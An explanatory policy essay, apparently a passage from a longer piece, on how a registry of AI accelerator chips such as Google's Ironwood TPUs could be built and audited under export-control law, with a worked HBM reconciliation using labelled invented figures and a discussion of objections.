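A company can export a chip without selling it. Under the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, sending an item out of the country in any manner is an export, so Google exports a TPU when it ships one from Iowa to its own data centre in Finland. Whether Google needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination and the user. A shipment from one foreign country to another is a re-export. A change of user or use within a foreign country is an in-country transfer, so moving a TPU between two of Google's Finnish buildings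 would normally be neither a re-export nor a transfer.

Licences are a poor basis for counting chips, even when the law requires them. Lau and colleagues report that none of the 880,000 chips the Commerce Department had approved for Chinese buyers had shipped by May. Counting those licences as deliveries would have overstated China's stock by 880,000 chips.

Commerce's foundry due-diligence rule of January 2025 is meant to stop Chinese designers from ordering chips through front companies. A foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI accelerator unless the designer has approval or a trusted packager confirms that the chip has too few transistors to be one. The rule concerns who orders chips more than how many they order, so it does not provide a running total of Google's TPUs.

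The closest American measure to a registry is the Chip Security Act, which was not yet law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill.

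The Act has become milder since 2025. The Senate text from that year (US Congress, 2025) would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days. The June 2026 version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), gives Commerce a year and also accepts on-site inventories. A company headquartered in the United States could instead attest that all its chips are accounted for, if it can show that it controls them from operation to disposal. Google could probably use that option for TPUs abroad. It would then tell Commerce that no chips were missing, but not necessarily how many it had.

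Huizenga's version would also let Commerce record each covered chip's location and current user, and require anyone involved in its design, manufacture or sale to provide the necessary information. This record could become a registry, but only of chips abroad. The requirements would not apply to chips in the United States, so a TPU shipped from Malaysia to Iowa, for example, would not be included. Companies that only manufacture chips, such as TSMC, would not have to provide the security mechanism, though Commerce could apparently still ask them for information.

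The House committee backed a separate bill in January that would require licences to export, re-export or transfer within a country any chip above a set level of power, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). A version of the bill, the AI Overwatch Act, is in the same defence package. On 16 November, Commerce issued an interim rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. To enforce the rule, officials need to know who uses a chip as well as who owns it.

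In the European Union, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use and installed power every year. This threshold is low, enough to run only about 290 Ironwood TPUs. The reports could help to find sites and set upper limits on chip counts, but they don't list accelerators by type. EU controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, apply to listed items leaving the Union even if they haven't been sold.

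Taiwan requires permits to export strategic high-tech goods, and shipments need customs declarations. If officials required the chip model and serial number on each declaration, they could record most TPUs as they left Taiwan. Other countries would need the same rule to record chips packaged there.

### Reconciling one million Ironwoods

With compulsory records, an auditor could check the number of chips against the parts delivered to make them. The Next Platform described eight HBM stacks on each Ironwood. Google's figure of 192 gigabytes is consistent with this, since it gives 24 gigabytes per stack, a standard size. At a packaging yield of 97%, one million working chips need:

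1,000,000 × 8 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 8.25 million stacks

The auditor adds the year's deliveries to the opening stock and subtracts every known use. All the stock and delivery figures here are invented.

| Entry | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| In stock on 1 January | 400,000 |
| Delivered by memory makers | +9,100,000 |
| In one million working Ironwoods | −8,000,000 |
| Lost in failed packages | −247,000 |
| In stock on 31 December | −840,000 |
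| Unexplained | 413,000 |

The unexplained stacks are 5% of the 8.25 million, enough for about 50,000 more Ironwoods:

413,000 × 0.97 ÷ 8 ≈ 50,000

Those chips would equal about 117,000 H100s and need 85 megawatts of power. At 40% of their peak speed, they would take about three hours to perform the 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues want to prohibit. An inspector enforcing that limit therefore could not ignore a 5% gap, although an analyst could when drawing a trend line.

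The gap doesn't prove that anyone hid chips, because a clerk may have entered a delivery twice, or a plant may have used the stacks for tests or in another product. Public estimates are too imprecise to detect a gap this small. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates Google's share of the HBM market at 8%, while TrendForce estimates it at 9%. That one-point difference was worth $350 million, or the memory for about 118,000 Ironwoods.

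The easiest way to hide chips from the ledger is to underreport the packaging yield. A packager that starts 1,053,000 Ironwoods and reports a 95% yield would record one million working chips. If the true yield is 99%, it has about 42,000 more. Both yields are within the normal range for TSMC's CoWoS-S process, so the auditor can't tell from the percentage alone which is true, and someone has to examine the failed packages.

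### Serial numbers and inspections

If each memory maker gave every stack a serial number and the packaging plant recorded which eight went into each package, inspectors would know the serial numbers of the 413,000 unexplained stacks and could look for them. The plant would keep failed packages until an inspector had checked their numbers and seen them destroyed. These checks would also establish the true yield.

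Completed chips should stay in the register until they are destroyed, even if the owner has written off their value. Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of inventory after export restrictions on its H20 chip in April 2025. Epoch AI converts this to 600,000 to 700,000 GPUs, which still existed after losing most of their value in Nvidia's accounts.

Inspectors can check a large register with a small sample. If a share *p* of the entries is false, the chance that *n* randomly chosen entries include at least one false one is:

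1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, checking those for about 300 chips gives a 95% chance of finding a false one. If 0.1% are false, it takes about 3,000 chips, which is still a small sample from a million.

This test can only reveal registered chips that aren't where they should be. To find unregistered chips, inspectors have to choose racks inside the building and look up the chips' numbers. A secret building is even harder to find. If 50,000 hidden Ironwoods were at one of 500 large sites and inspectors visited 50 at random, they would have a 10% chance of choosing the right one. Starting with electricity records would work better, because the 85 megawatts the chips would draw is hard to conceal.

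Employees could also report hidden chips. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A similar reward for reporting false register entries would make it riskier to hide a large site, because any of its many staff could report it.

### Objections to a registry

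Companies can reasonably object that a registry would expose trade secrets. A competitor who knew how many Ironwoods Broadcom sold could divide revenue by that number to get the price, and TSMC's records would reveal its yields. Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes FlexHEG devices that would let inspectors check compliance without seeing everything a chip does, but these wouldn't protect sales records. A simpler answer is to keep company entries confidential and publish delayed totals. Cambricon already publishes such totals, so disclosing them need not ruin a company, but yields and customer lists need stronger protection.

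Cost is a weak objection to a basic register, because companies already track expensive equipment. Even if registration cost $10 per chip, it would add less than 0.1% to the price of a $12,000 Ironwood. Inspections and new hardware would cost more, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests international funding for countries that can't afford them. Eastland reports that Nvidia now requires smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software, which makes it much harder for the industry to argue, as it used to, that location tracking is untested and perhaps infeasible.

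The risk of state surveillance depends on what the register contains. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests limiting it to certain chips or to large quantities, where individuals' privacy is less at stake. This is a good solution if the register lists only owners and locations, but less convincing if it also records who rents each chip and for what. Officials should keep that additional information separate and collect it only when a specific rule requires it.

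A pause button raises a different worry about state power. Buterin responds that the signing bodies could not single anyone out. But his design needs all three signatures, so any one body could stop the world's industrial AI hardware by refusing to sign, or by failing to sign after a cyberattack. An inventory doesn't carry this risk, and a government could adopt one without adopting a pause button.

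Countries outside the system are the most serious problem for a global limit. Supporters answer that very few factories can make these chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counts fewer than two dozen facilities for chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* considers it very hard to build a secret factory for untracked "ghost chips". This is persuasive for TPUs and Trainium, but it doesn't help with known factories whose government refuses to report. Scher and colleagues therefore want the United States and China to lead the agreement together, though they concede that the political will doesn't exist yet.

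One critic of Buterin's proposal made the same point more bluntly, telling him that a pause was naive without military enforcement, according to Coinlive. Buterin agreed that it would be daunting but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult, which doesn't answer the question of enforcement. A registry could still be worth having if only some countries joined, because it would give exact counts for their companies.

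For chips already installed, supporters propose that owners declare them and that inspectors add monitoring devices later. An auditor could compare Google's declaration of Ironwood chips with Broadcom's past deliveries, so a large omission would be hard to hide. Older chips are harder to check because Google may have scrapped some without keeping proof. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 2.4 million TPU v5e chips by late 2025. If Google claimed to have scrapped a tenth of them and could not prove it, about 240,000 chips, equivalent to some 47,000 H100s, would be unaccounted for. The regulator should keep them on the register as "unverified" until Google produces the chips or evidence of their destruction.
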